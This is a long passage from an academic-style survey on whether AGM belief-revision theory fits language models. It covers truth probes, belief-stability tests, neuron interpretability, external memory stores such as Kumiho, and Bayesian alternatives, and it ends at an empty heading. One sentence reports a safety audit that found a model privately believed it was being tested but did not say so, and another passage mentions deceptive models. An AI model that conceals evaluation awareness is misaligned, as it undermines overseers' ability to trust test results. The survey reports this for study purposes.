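In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained probes without truth labels, by looking for a signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Their data contained no negations, however, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. One possible explanation is that the probes had learned to detect whether the things a sentence mentions usually go together. Such a probe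 would be right about "Paris is the capital of France" but wrong about "Penguins cannot fly".

### Belief, disbelief and suspended judgment

A probe with two labels classifies every statement as true or false, but an agent in AGM theory may believe neither a statement nor its negation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses a probe with a third class for statements that are neither true nor false. One example is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", in which both names come from a name generator. For each statement, the probe outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest determines the model's state for that statement.

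| Statement | True | False | Neither | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Believed |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | Disbelieved |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Suspended |
| Arthur Green is an architect | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Believed |

These states correspond only loosely to the three options in AGM theory: p is in K, ¬p is in K, or neither is. As the last row shows, a statement can count as believed with a probability only a little above one third. The probe also treats "Green is not an architect" as a separate statement, so the rule allows both it and "Green is an architect" to count as believed, in which case K would contain every sentence.

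Another problem is that the third class may not represent suspended judgment. An agent who suspends judgment understands a claim but has not settled whether it is true, whereas a claim about Norminsk refers to something that does not exist. A probe that learns the class from invented names might detect unfamiliar words instead of open questions. A better test would be an ordinary claim that no model could settle, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

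### When a decoded state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

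Coherence is the requirement closest to AGM theory. The decoded beliefs should be consistent or nearly so, the same method should work for "p and q" as for p and q separately, and rewordings such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein accept near-consistency, but that is not enough for a set closed under classical logic. Coherence also doesn't single out belief, since judgments of what is "true according to most Westerners" could be just as coherent. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe rarely gave exactly coherent measurements, though modest adjustments usually made them so. They tested coherence between two statements and a conditional linking them, but not between a statement and its negation.

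Uniformity means that one decoder works across subjects. The evidence for it is weaker. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction of truth could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Probes also worked better at later layers for sentences with more logical structure, perhaps because a model evaluates the parts of "A and B" before the whole. A decoder that allowed for these differences might still be uniform, but it would be more complicated than a single direction.

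Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Researchers test this by changing the state and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, that suggests it was using the belief. Chalmers gives the real example of a network trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could read from its activations whether a black tile was on a given square. When researchers altered the activations to represent a white tile there, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Tests like this are harder for a chatbot because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two use them to write different things.

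### Changing what counts as true

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how stable models' truth judgments are. Their framework, P-StaT, changes which statements count as true and measures how many factually true statements lose that status. They applied it to 21 open models with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, drug uses and word meanings.

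The changes involve statements with no truth value in the real world. Some are fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and probably resemble text the models saw in training. Others are synthetic, like the one about Norminsk, and name things the models are unlikely to have seen anything about.

In the behavioural test, a prompt lists 100 of these statements and then asks the model to classify a real truth as true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of truths that a model accepts without the list but not with it. These are the median rates across models for two of the subjects.

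| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, spelled like real names and words | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

If the listed statements count as new information, these results violate Vacuity. A claim about Norminsk does not contradict the claim that Surat is in India, so an agent who learns it should simply add it. But the prompt lists the statements without saying that they are true. A model that has just processed a hundred lines about invented places may answer "neither" more readily without having changed its view of Surat. Dies and colleagues count "neither" as a retraction, along with "false". The length of the prompt is probably not the cause, since the pattern was similar when the comparison prompt contained true statements instead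 of no statements.

The retractions followed patterns. In 15 of the 21 models they included rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine, and in 10 they included ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. Dies and colleagues, who used another language model to suggest these themes, describe the analysis as exploratory.

For the internal version of the test, the researchers retrained the probe after moving the synthetic or fictional statements into the "true" class. Far fewer real truths dropped out of that class than in the behavioural test: under 2 per cent for cities, under 4 per cent for drugs and under 8 per cent for word meanings. The two tests change different things, so this gap doesn't show that the models' internal beliefs are more stable than their answers. In the behavioural test, the added text changes the model's activations. In the probe test, the activations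 for "Surat is in India" stay the same and only the labels used to train the probe change. The low rates therefore show that real truths form a distinct group, which stays mostly on the true side when the boundary is redrawn. To test whether the model keeps its belief about Surat after reading a hundred lines about invented places, researchers would have to apply the original probe to the sentence when it follows those lines.

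P-StaT is also relevant to uniformity, because it uses a separate probe for each subject and takes activations from the layer where true statements were easiest to separate from the rest. The best layers for the three subjects were within five layers of each other in 17 of the 21 models, but in the chat version of Qwen2.5-72B they were layers 79, 69 and 40. A single K for that model would have to combine readings from quite different stages of its processing.

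### Reading individual neurons

A probe combines activity across many neurons. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, seemed to rule out reading neurons one by one, but work from late 2026 suggests they are more interpretable than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative range of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

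Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role grows during training. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports a more demanding test on another Qwen model. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

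For AGM theory, the most relevant results are about facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed and still readable.

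This weakens the 1990 argument against beliefs, which required that individual hidden units have no natural interpretation, but it does not show that facts are separable. One neuron in the study helps the model name both the Gospel writer John and John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's role is easy to describe, but switching it off could affect both facts.

Reading every neuron also becomes more work as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

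Researchers are still far from a complete explanation of a large model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this goal has proved difficult and that Anthropic's team now gives priority to safety work that can produce results sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier than explaining the mechanisms in full, though tools that do this are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

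### What a probe leaves undecided

A truth probe can test any sentence an observer supplies, but it cannot find beliefs that nobody thought to test. Chalmers describes a partial remedy that Feng and colleagues developed in 2024. One probe detects names in a passage, another detects countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country, so the method can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without anyone supplying that sentence. Researchers still choose the categories in advance, and the result reflects information about Greg in the passage rather than what the model learned in training.

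Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed categories in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In a safety audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly require the descriptions to be faithful. The descriptions also cover only what is active at the time, a tiny part of K.

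Another difficulty is that the training labels record whether a sentence is true, not whether the model believes it. If a model falsely believes that Green is a dentist, that sentence is labeled "false", and training pushes the probe to agree with the label instead of the model. Restricting the training set to facts the model surely knows avoids this conflict, but when the probe is later used and classifies a false sentence as believed, the observer cannot tell from that alone whether the model or the probe is mistaken.

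A probe may also find information that plays no part in what the model does. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and similar tools can produce equally plausible findings in networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input words, and a probe can use that dependence. Comparing a trained model with a random one helps expose the problem, and interventions like the one on the Othello network provide stronger evidence that a model uses the information.

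Even a probe that passed all these tests would supply only K, and AGM theory is about how K changes. Herrmann and Levinstein leave change over time out of their requirements, partly because researchers had not yet developed good ways to compare a model's belief sets at different times. Pushing activations along the direction of truth does not show how K should change. Suppose someone pushes "Green is an architect" from "true" to "neither". The readings for "Green studied at the architecture school" and "if he studied there, he is an architect" may stay at "true", in which case the decoded set violates Closure. The probe does not determine which of these two sentences to give up. The push also lasts only while the model processes that text, so the belief in the weights remains.

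A probe could still help check a change made by other means. For example, an observer could decode K before and after an edit to the weights and see whether unrelated beliefs survived. But the edit may also shift the activation patterns that the probe learned to classify, so the reading could change because the probe no longer fits the model rather than because the model's beliefs changed.

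## Keeping beliefs in an explicit store outside the model

A truth probe can test sentences against a model's activations, but it can't revise the beliefs it detects. Engineers can instead write the beliefs as sentences in a store outside the model, where sentences can be added or deleted directly, and apply revision rules to the store. The language model turns text into sentences for the store, predicts which of them support or contradict each other, and answers questions with the relevant sentences in its prompt.

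### Belief bases

Because a full belief set is infinite, researchers in the 1990s and 2000s extended AGM theory to finite belief bases, as Almeida and Casals describe. A derived belief is removed when it loses its support in the base.

A base also carries more information than the belief set it generates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The two bases generate the same belief set. When both men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she won't. In the original theory, only a difference in how they choose which beliefs to keep could explain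 this.

Kernel contraction is one way to remove a belief from a base. It finds every minimal group of sentences that implies the unwanted one and deletes at least one sentence from each group. Suppose a store contains "Arthur Green studied at the architecture school" (p), "if he studied there, he is an architect" (p→q) and "he is an architect" (q). The minimal groups that imply q are q alone and p with p→q, so giving up q means deleting q and also deleting p or p→q.

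Recovery fails for belief bases, and in some cases this is the right result. If a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads", giving up the first means losing both, since the second implies it. Relearning that the coin was tossed brings back only that sentence, whereas Recovery would require "the coin landed heads" to return as well. Another postulate, Relevance, prevents needless losses. Under it, an agent who gives up q may also drop r only if some set of its old beliefs, including all those it keeps, does not imply q but would imply it with r added.

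### Recording the reasons

In Doyle's truth maintenance systems, every sentence is either "in" or "out", and each has justifications that name the sentences it rests on. If "Green is an architect" rests on "the professional register lists him", withdrawing the second sentence puts the first one out, unless it has another justification. The program then relabels whatever depended on the first. A justification can also require a sentence such as "the register is unreliable" to be out.

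AGM theory has no such links, and Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, consider this a fatal omission. Suppose an agent believes an object is red because it looks red, and then learns that red lights are shining on it. The news is consistent with the belief, because red things also look red under red light. Vacuity therefore requires the agent to add the news and keep the belief. But a sensible agent would drop the belief, because its only reason for holding it no longer counts. Pollock and Gillies call such news an undercutting defeater. They conclude that virtually all the AGM postulates are false, and propose that the input to a revision should be a whole argument, which the agent adds to a graph of its inferences.

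A defender of AGM can reply that the agent should contract "the object is red" on learning about the red lights, as the agent in Green's case did on learning that its source was worthless, but then someone has to make the difficult judgment that the belief has lost its support before the theory applies. Switching to a belief base does not help, because "the object looks red", "the object is red" and "red lights are shining on it" are consistent with one another. Doyle's justifications do handle the case, because they can make the belief that the object is red depend on "red lights are shining on it" not being believed.

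### BeliefBank and REFLEX

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built an early belief store for a language model in *BeliefBank* (2021). The store records the model's yes-or-no answers and the constraints that link them, each with a weight. A solver then looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of the original answers it changes and the constraints it violates.

To illustrate with invented weights, suppose a model's answers are that Green studied at the school (0.9) and that he is not an architect (0.6), while the constraint that the school's graduates are architects has weight 0.8. These conflict, and reversing the second answer gives up a weight of 0.6, less than reversing the first or violating the constraint, so the store now lists Green as an architect. Later prompts to the model include relevant beliefs from the store. In a controlled test, the answers became more consistent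 and more accurate.

The weights serve as an entrenchment ordering, but they come partly from the model's confidence, so a wrong answer given with high confidence can overturn a correct one given with less. The system also does not satisfy the Success postulate, because it can reject a new answer in favor of older ones. That seems right when the input is a fallible model's answer.

People had to supply BeliefBank's constraints. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues described in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), has the model generate them instead. It prompts the model for reasons that would support each candidate answer, checks whether the model accepts those reasons, and builds a graph that the solver makes consistent. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points without harming overall accuracy, so a store can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

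### An agent memory with AGM operations

Interest in such stores has grown with AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks over many sessions and needs a lasting memory. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial memory system whose operations are modelled on AGM theory. Kumiho stores each item, such as a user's colour preference, as a series of unalterable versions. Movable labels mark the versions in force, whose contents together form the belief base.

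| Operation | What Kumiho does |
|---|---|
| Expansion | Writes a version with the new sentence added to the old content, and removes no labels |
| Contraction | Removes the label from every version that contains the sentence, or hides the item from ordinary searches |
| Revision | Writes a new version, links it to the one it replaces, and moves the "current" label to it |

The system erases nothing, so an operator can look up what the agent believed on any earlier date. Other links record what depends on a belief. If a user who liked warm colours now prefers cool ones, the system can flag for review an earth-tone palette chosen to suit the old preference. The agent then decides whether to change the palette.

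Park offers proofs that these operations satisfy Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, as well as Relevance and the related postulate Core-Retainment. The proofs treat each stored entry as an atom, a basic sentence with no logical connection to any other. An automated suite of 49 tests, including ten revisions of one item in quick succession, found no violations.

Two of Park's proofs fail. Park says Vacuity does not apply when a user's favourite colour changes from blue to black, because the new belief contradicts the old one. But the proof of Consistency assumes that distinct atoms never contradict each other. Under that assumption, "blue" and "black" are compatible, and Vacuity requires the agent to keep both. A rule that each item has only one current value would make them conflict, but Park says the logic cannot express such rules.

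The proof of Relevance has a different gap. If one version contains three unrelated beliefs, contracting by one of them removes all three. Park counts the other two as relevant because they shared a version with the first, but the postulate requires that they help imply the belief being removed. Storing one belief per item, which Kumiho allows, would solve this. Since every test passed, the suite either never contracted a version with several unrelated beliefs or used the looser reading of the postulate.

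A later search for "favorite color" still returned both versions of the colour preference; the outdated "blue" scored 4.70 and "black" scored 3.27. The agent is instructed to prefer the newer memory, so at this step the revision depends on the language model following that instruction.

Kumiho got 374 of 401 items right, or 93.3 per cent, on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of long conversations in which a remark has to be connected with something said weeks or months before. GPT-4o, by then an old model, wrote the answers. When the benchmark's creators ran Kumiho themselves, it scored in the mid-80s. The best published result for another system was 45.7 per cent.

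Little of this seems to come from belief revision. An earlier run on 200 entries, before Park improved how the system indexes and filters memories, scored 61.6 per cent. The formal tests check the database operations, and the conversation benchmarks check recall. Park says the evaluation still lacks a benchmark whose answers depend on correct revision.

### What the logic costs

Even if people typed flawless formulas into the store, revising it could still take a lot of computation. AGM revision requires checking what a set of sentences implies, and a sentence follows only if it is true in every possible world that fits the set. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete. For problems in this class, a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no, but no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Good solvers are often fast in practice,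 and approximations are faster still, but it is poorly understood how much of AGM's guarantee an approximation keeps.

For a broad class of logics, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) proved in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* that every non-finitary logic has infinitely many AGM contraction functions that no program can compute. A logic is finitary if it has only finitely many sentences that are not equivalent to one another. Propositional logic with a fixed list of basic sentences is finitary. A logic of time is not, because "Mauricio swims" can be extended to "Mauricio swims tomorrow", "Mauricio swims the day after tomorrow" and so on without end. Restricting which belief sets the agent may hold does not make all the contraction functions computable.

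Some contraction functions must be uncomputable, because the basic postulates leave the agent a separate choice for each of infinitely many sentences, which allows more contraction functions than there are programs. But for one widely used logic of time, Klumpp and Ribeiro constructed infinitely many computable contraction functions that satisfy all eight postulates. They represented both the beliefs and the preferences among them as automata, simple machines with finitely many states. A designer can choose one of these functions, though AGM theory gives no reason to prefer it to an uncomputable one.

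The designer also still has to supply the preferences among beliefs. Park leaves the two supplementary postulates unproved because they require an entrenchment ordering. He considers three sources for that ordering: how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, and a confidence score from a language model. None suits every belief. For a user's tastes, the latest statement should usually take precedence, but for facts the amount of evidence matters more.

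Almeida and Casals think the theory of belief bases is mature enough for use in real agents. Their roadmap goes back to programs from the 1970s and 1980s, including Doyle's, whose designers had to care about running time and incremental updates. AGM theory specifies what a revision should achieve but gives little guidance on data structures or algorithms.

Kumiho needs only a handful of database steps to revise an item because it does almost no logic, and no atom implies another. In Green's case, a store like this would give up q by removing the entries that contain q, leaving p and p→q alone. Park accepts this deliberately, since detecting joint implications would require the computationally intensive reasoning that the design avoids. But a language model with both remaining sentences in its prompt can infer q again, so the result depends more on the model when the store performs less logic.

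### What the model adds to the cost

Even if logical inference were perfect and required no computation, someone would still have to translate ordinary language into the store's sentences. Park concedes that a model may store the same belief under different names or in different words at different times. Extensionality then holds for the stored atoms but not for what users say. If "prefers cool tones" is stored under "colour preference" and an equivalent remark under "bedroom design", a correction may reach only one of them.

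Truth maintenance is harder because it needs a record of which premises led to each conclusion. A rule-based program can write that record as it works. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that a language model produces no such record, and that rerunning the model cannot recover one. The paper proposes breaking an agent's output into narrow claims and storing the support for each claim when the agent makes it. Withdrawing a source then requires no further model calls, and took 1 to 21 milliseconds in a graph of 24,381 items.

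Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language, using dependency links that people had annotated in advance. The system gives each memory one of four states instead of "in" or "out". If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes "superseded", a claim that depended on it "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". The system can still use the old records to answer questions about the past. On 300 test questions, turning off the spread of changes between linked memories raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test did not show whether a model could find the links itself.

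Other systems use a model to supply the links. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts justifications from dialogue while seeing only a limited part of the store. *TRACE* (2026) describes a broad scan for memories that a new observation might affect, followed by a check of each candidate. For example, a confirmed change of destination should invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a chat about train travel should not change the itinerary. Both steps rely on a model to judge which beliefs affect which others, even though the beliefs are stored outside it, so the system can miss dependencies.

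Letting the model tidy the store introduces new errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents forced to keep merging their experiences into general lessons did worse than agents that could choose to keep the original episodes. This favours designs like Kumiho's, which keep old versions.

The model's parameters may also contradict the store. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four places where an agent's beliefs may be held: explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters. Revising the explicit memory does not directly change the other three.

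Even when the right record reaches the prompt, the model may not use it. In 21 of Kumiho's 27 failures on LoCoMo-Plus, the system had retrieved the relevant memory, but the model ignored it or invented details around it. When one user mentioned enjoying new desserts, the system retrieved the fact that she had given up sugar, but the model made up a recipe for dairy-free ice cream. Stronger models reduce this problem. With the same memories, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised accuracy from about 88 to 93.3 per cent.

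On another benchmark, Kumiho correctly declined to answer 97.5 per cent of 446 questions designed to elicit invented answers. Park attributes this to the store, which contains nothing fabricated. But the questions were about people in the benchmark's conversations, and the model's weights held little information about them. A harder test would use questions on which the store contradicts what the model learned in training.

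*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) proposes a way to track such disagreement for a simpler kind of model, a classifier, which assigns cases to categories. The store is a set of rules that approximately describes the classifier. Users correct the rules, and belief-change operations incorporate the corrections. During development, a correction overrides the existing rules. During evaluation, the two have equal standing, and after deployment the existing rules take priority. The Success postulate therefore holds only in development.

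If nobody retrains the classifier, the corrected rules may no longer describe it accurately. The proposal therefore measures how well each rule fits the classifier. If a rule approves loans for applicants with high incomes, and the classifier approves 45 of the 50 known high-income applicants, the rule's coherence is 0.9. Designers can set a minimum coherence to limit how far the rules drift from the classifier.

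A similar measure for a language model would be the share of stored sentences that it affirms without the store in its prompt. The sentences it does not affirm would show which answers depend on retrieval. A low share would not mean that the store is wrong, since the store may hold newer facts. The share would also depend on how each question was worded.

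## Replacing AGM with degrees of belief

An external store either contains a sentence or does not, whereas the language model that uses it works with probabilities. One response to this mismatch is to treat a model's epistemic state as a set of credences, or degrees of belief, instead of AGM's all-or-nothing beliefs. The laws of probability then determine how the credences should change.

### Why choose a Bayesian standard

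Hase and colleagues use Bayesian updating as the standard for changing a model's beliefs, partly because AGM theory handles only full belief. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. This should change its credence that the species is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much. AGM theory cannot represent this change, because neither "it is venomous" nor its negation belongs in the belief set K before or after the update.

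They also cite the standard argument that Bayesian agents systematically do better than others in prediction games, such as betting on future events. The classic illustration is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of A and B will occur, and an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A occurs, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on B. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and is certain to get back only $1. Credences that obey the laws of probability prevent such losses. A version in which the agent bets both before and after the evidence arrives supports the Bayesian rule for changing credences.

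That rule does not settle what an agent should conclude. Hase and colleagues imagine someone who has seen only black ravens and now learns that an unexamined object is a green apple. If it was the last object left to check, all ravens are certainly black, but if billions of objects remain, the apple provides almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two rational agents with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so an observer cannot evaluate a model's update without knowing its other credences.

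### Conditioning compared with revision

When a Bayesian agent becomes certain of B, its new credence in A is

P(A | B) = P(A∧B) / P(B)

This operation, called conditioning, removes the worlds in which B is false and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. Let p again be "Arthur Green studied at the architecture school" and q "Arthur Green is an architect". The agent below is certain that if Green studied at the school, he is an architect, but unsure whether he studied there.

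| World | At first | After learning q | After learning p instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Only q true | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both false | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only p true | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare conditioning with AGM revision, let K contain the sentences with probability 1, since lower thresholds lead to the lottery paradox. At first K is Cn({p→q}). Learning p changes it to Cn({p, q}), which is also the result of AGM revision. With finitely many worlds, conditioning and AGM revision always agree when the input has a probability above zero. Conditioning then keeps exactly the worlds that the agent still considered possible and that fit the input, as Vacuity requires. Degrees of belief also record changes that don't appear in K. For example, learning q doubles the agent's credence in p from 0.4 to 0.8, but p is outside K both before and after.

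Now suppose that learning p has made the agent certain that Green is an architect, and the agent then learns that he is not. The probability of ¬q is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. AGM revision gives one because the plausibility ordering also ranks the worlds that the agent had ruled out. AGM theory was built mainly to correct firm beliefs, which conditioning alone cannot do.

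A Bayesian can reply that an agent should never be so certain. Suppose it gives "both true" a probability of 0.9998, "both false" 0.00015 and "only p true" 0.00005. On learning ¬q, it moves to 0.75 for "both false" and 0.25 for "only p true". This result depends only on the ratio of the two small initial probabilities, which serve the same purpose as a plausibility ordering. Errors in them too small to affect any ordinary answer could reverse which possibility ends up more probable.

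A language model can state a probability of zero in words, even though its token probabilities never reach zero. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a set of psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. After seeing evidence, the models reported credences close to those Bayes' theorem implied from their earlier answers. But in one experiment, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability if the hypothesis was false. Conditioning on such evidence makes the hypothesis certain, and further conditioning cannot lower its probability.

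Another reply treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by the formula, so an agent can have a credence given ¬q even when ¬q has probability zero. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) take this approach in *From Evidence to Belief* and point out that someone who sees a shark in a freshwater lake still draws conclusions from it. But the agent must have these conditional credences in addition to its ordinary ones, much as an AGM agent needs an ordering in addition to K.

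### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn devised ranking functions in 1982 as a middle way between AGM and probability, after finding Gärdenfors's account of conditional belief incomplete. A ranking function κ assigns each possible world a whole number or infinity, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves that world. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. An agent believes A if κ(¬A) is above 0, and the higher κ(¬A) is, the more firmly the agent believes A.

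To learn A with firmness n, the agent lowers the ranks of all the worlds where A is true by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. It shifts the ranks of all the other worlds by a single amount, so that the lowest becomes n. In this example, an agent believes that Green studied at the school and is an architect, then learns that he is not an architect.

| World | Before | After, with firmness 1 | After, with firmness 3 |
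|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Both false | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only p true | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only q true | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Either way, the agent now believes that Green neither studied at the school nor is an architect, as AGM revision with the same ordering would require. If it then learns that he did study there, it moves to "both true" if it had accepted the earlier correction with firmness 1, and to "only p true" if it had accepted it with firmness 3. The cautious and lexicographic policies gave the same two outcomes. AGM theory leaves the outcome to a separate choice of revision policy, whereas in Spohn's theory it follows from how firmly the agent accepted the correction.

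Ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of improbability, but they avoid the lottery paradox. A conjunction is false exactly when at least one of its parts is false, so κ(¬(A∧B)) is the smaller of κ(¬A) and κ(¬B). An agent that believes both parts therefore also believes the conjunction. In a fair lottery that some ticket must win, the proposition that a given ticket wins has rank 0 for at least one ticket, and by symmetry for every ticket. The agent therefore does not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

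An observer would have to convert a language model's probabilities into ranks and choose a scale for doing so, just as somebody had to choose a threshold for K. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.50 for "both true", 0.30 for "both false", 0.15 for "only p true" and 0.05 for "only q true". If each full tenfold drop from the most probable world counts as one rank, only "only q true" gets a rank above 0, and the model believes just that Green studied at the school if he is an architect. If each full halving counts as one rank, "only p true" also gets a rank above 0, and the model also believes that Green is an architect if he studied at the school.

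### The same propositions as before

Replacing AGM with degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem of distributed representations, because credences and ranks also attach to propositions and must respect the logical relations among them. Equivalent sentences must have equal probability, a sentence can't be more probable than its consequences, and the probabilities of p and ¬p must add up to 1. An observer therefore still has to say which numbers in a language model represent its credence that Green is an architect, and why rewording that claim should give the same number.

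The model's output probabilities form a distribution over strings of text, not over facts, so they don't give its degrees of belief. For example, raising the probability of "an architect" after "Arthur Green works as" leaves less for "a designer of buildings", because the probabilities of all continuations must add up to 1. Yet the two claims are nearly equivalent.

One clear advantage of degrees of belief is that researchers can measure how incoherent they are. In AGM, a single contradiction puts every sentence into K. The earlier credences of 0.80 that Green is an architect and 0.55 that he is not add up to 1.35, which is only 0.35 too high. Incoherence also does not rule out belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) observes that a decision maker can truthfully hold credences that break the laws of probability.

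### Incoherent updates and inconsistent bets

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models often broke basic probability identities and that their deviations were similar to those of people. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared five model families and found that larger and more capable models updated their credences in closer agreement with the theorem.

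In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. Each model received a random part of a record and gave a probability of diabetes, then received the rest and gave a new probability. They also asked each model how likely the additional measurements were with and without diabetes. A model that starts at 0.3 and considers the measurements four times as likely with diabetes as without should move to about 0.63.

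The mean squared difference between the reported and the calculated credence ranged from 0.06 for Llama to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or gaps of roughly 24 to 50 percentage points. The abstract gives the largest average difference as 30 per cent. Poor estimates of the measurements' likelihood could explain some of these gaps. But for every model except GPT-4o, the calculated credence predicted the real diagnosis better than the reported one, so those estimates contained information that the models did not use. In the same six models, the credence reported before the additional measurements also predicted the diagnosis better than the one reported after.

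Pal and colleagues then asked the models for credences on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had them bet against the market's probabilities. At best, a model bet on the side its credence favoured 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own credences more than half the time. Deference to the market would not explain this. A model with a credence of 0.6 that is shown a market price of 0.45 might lower its credence towards 0.45, but it should still bet on "yes" unless its credence falls below that price.

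*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, finding that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict their decisions, especially in highly capable models.

### BayesBench

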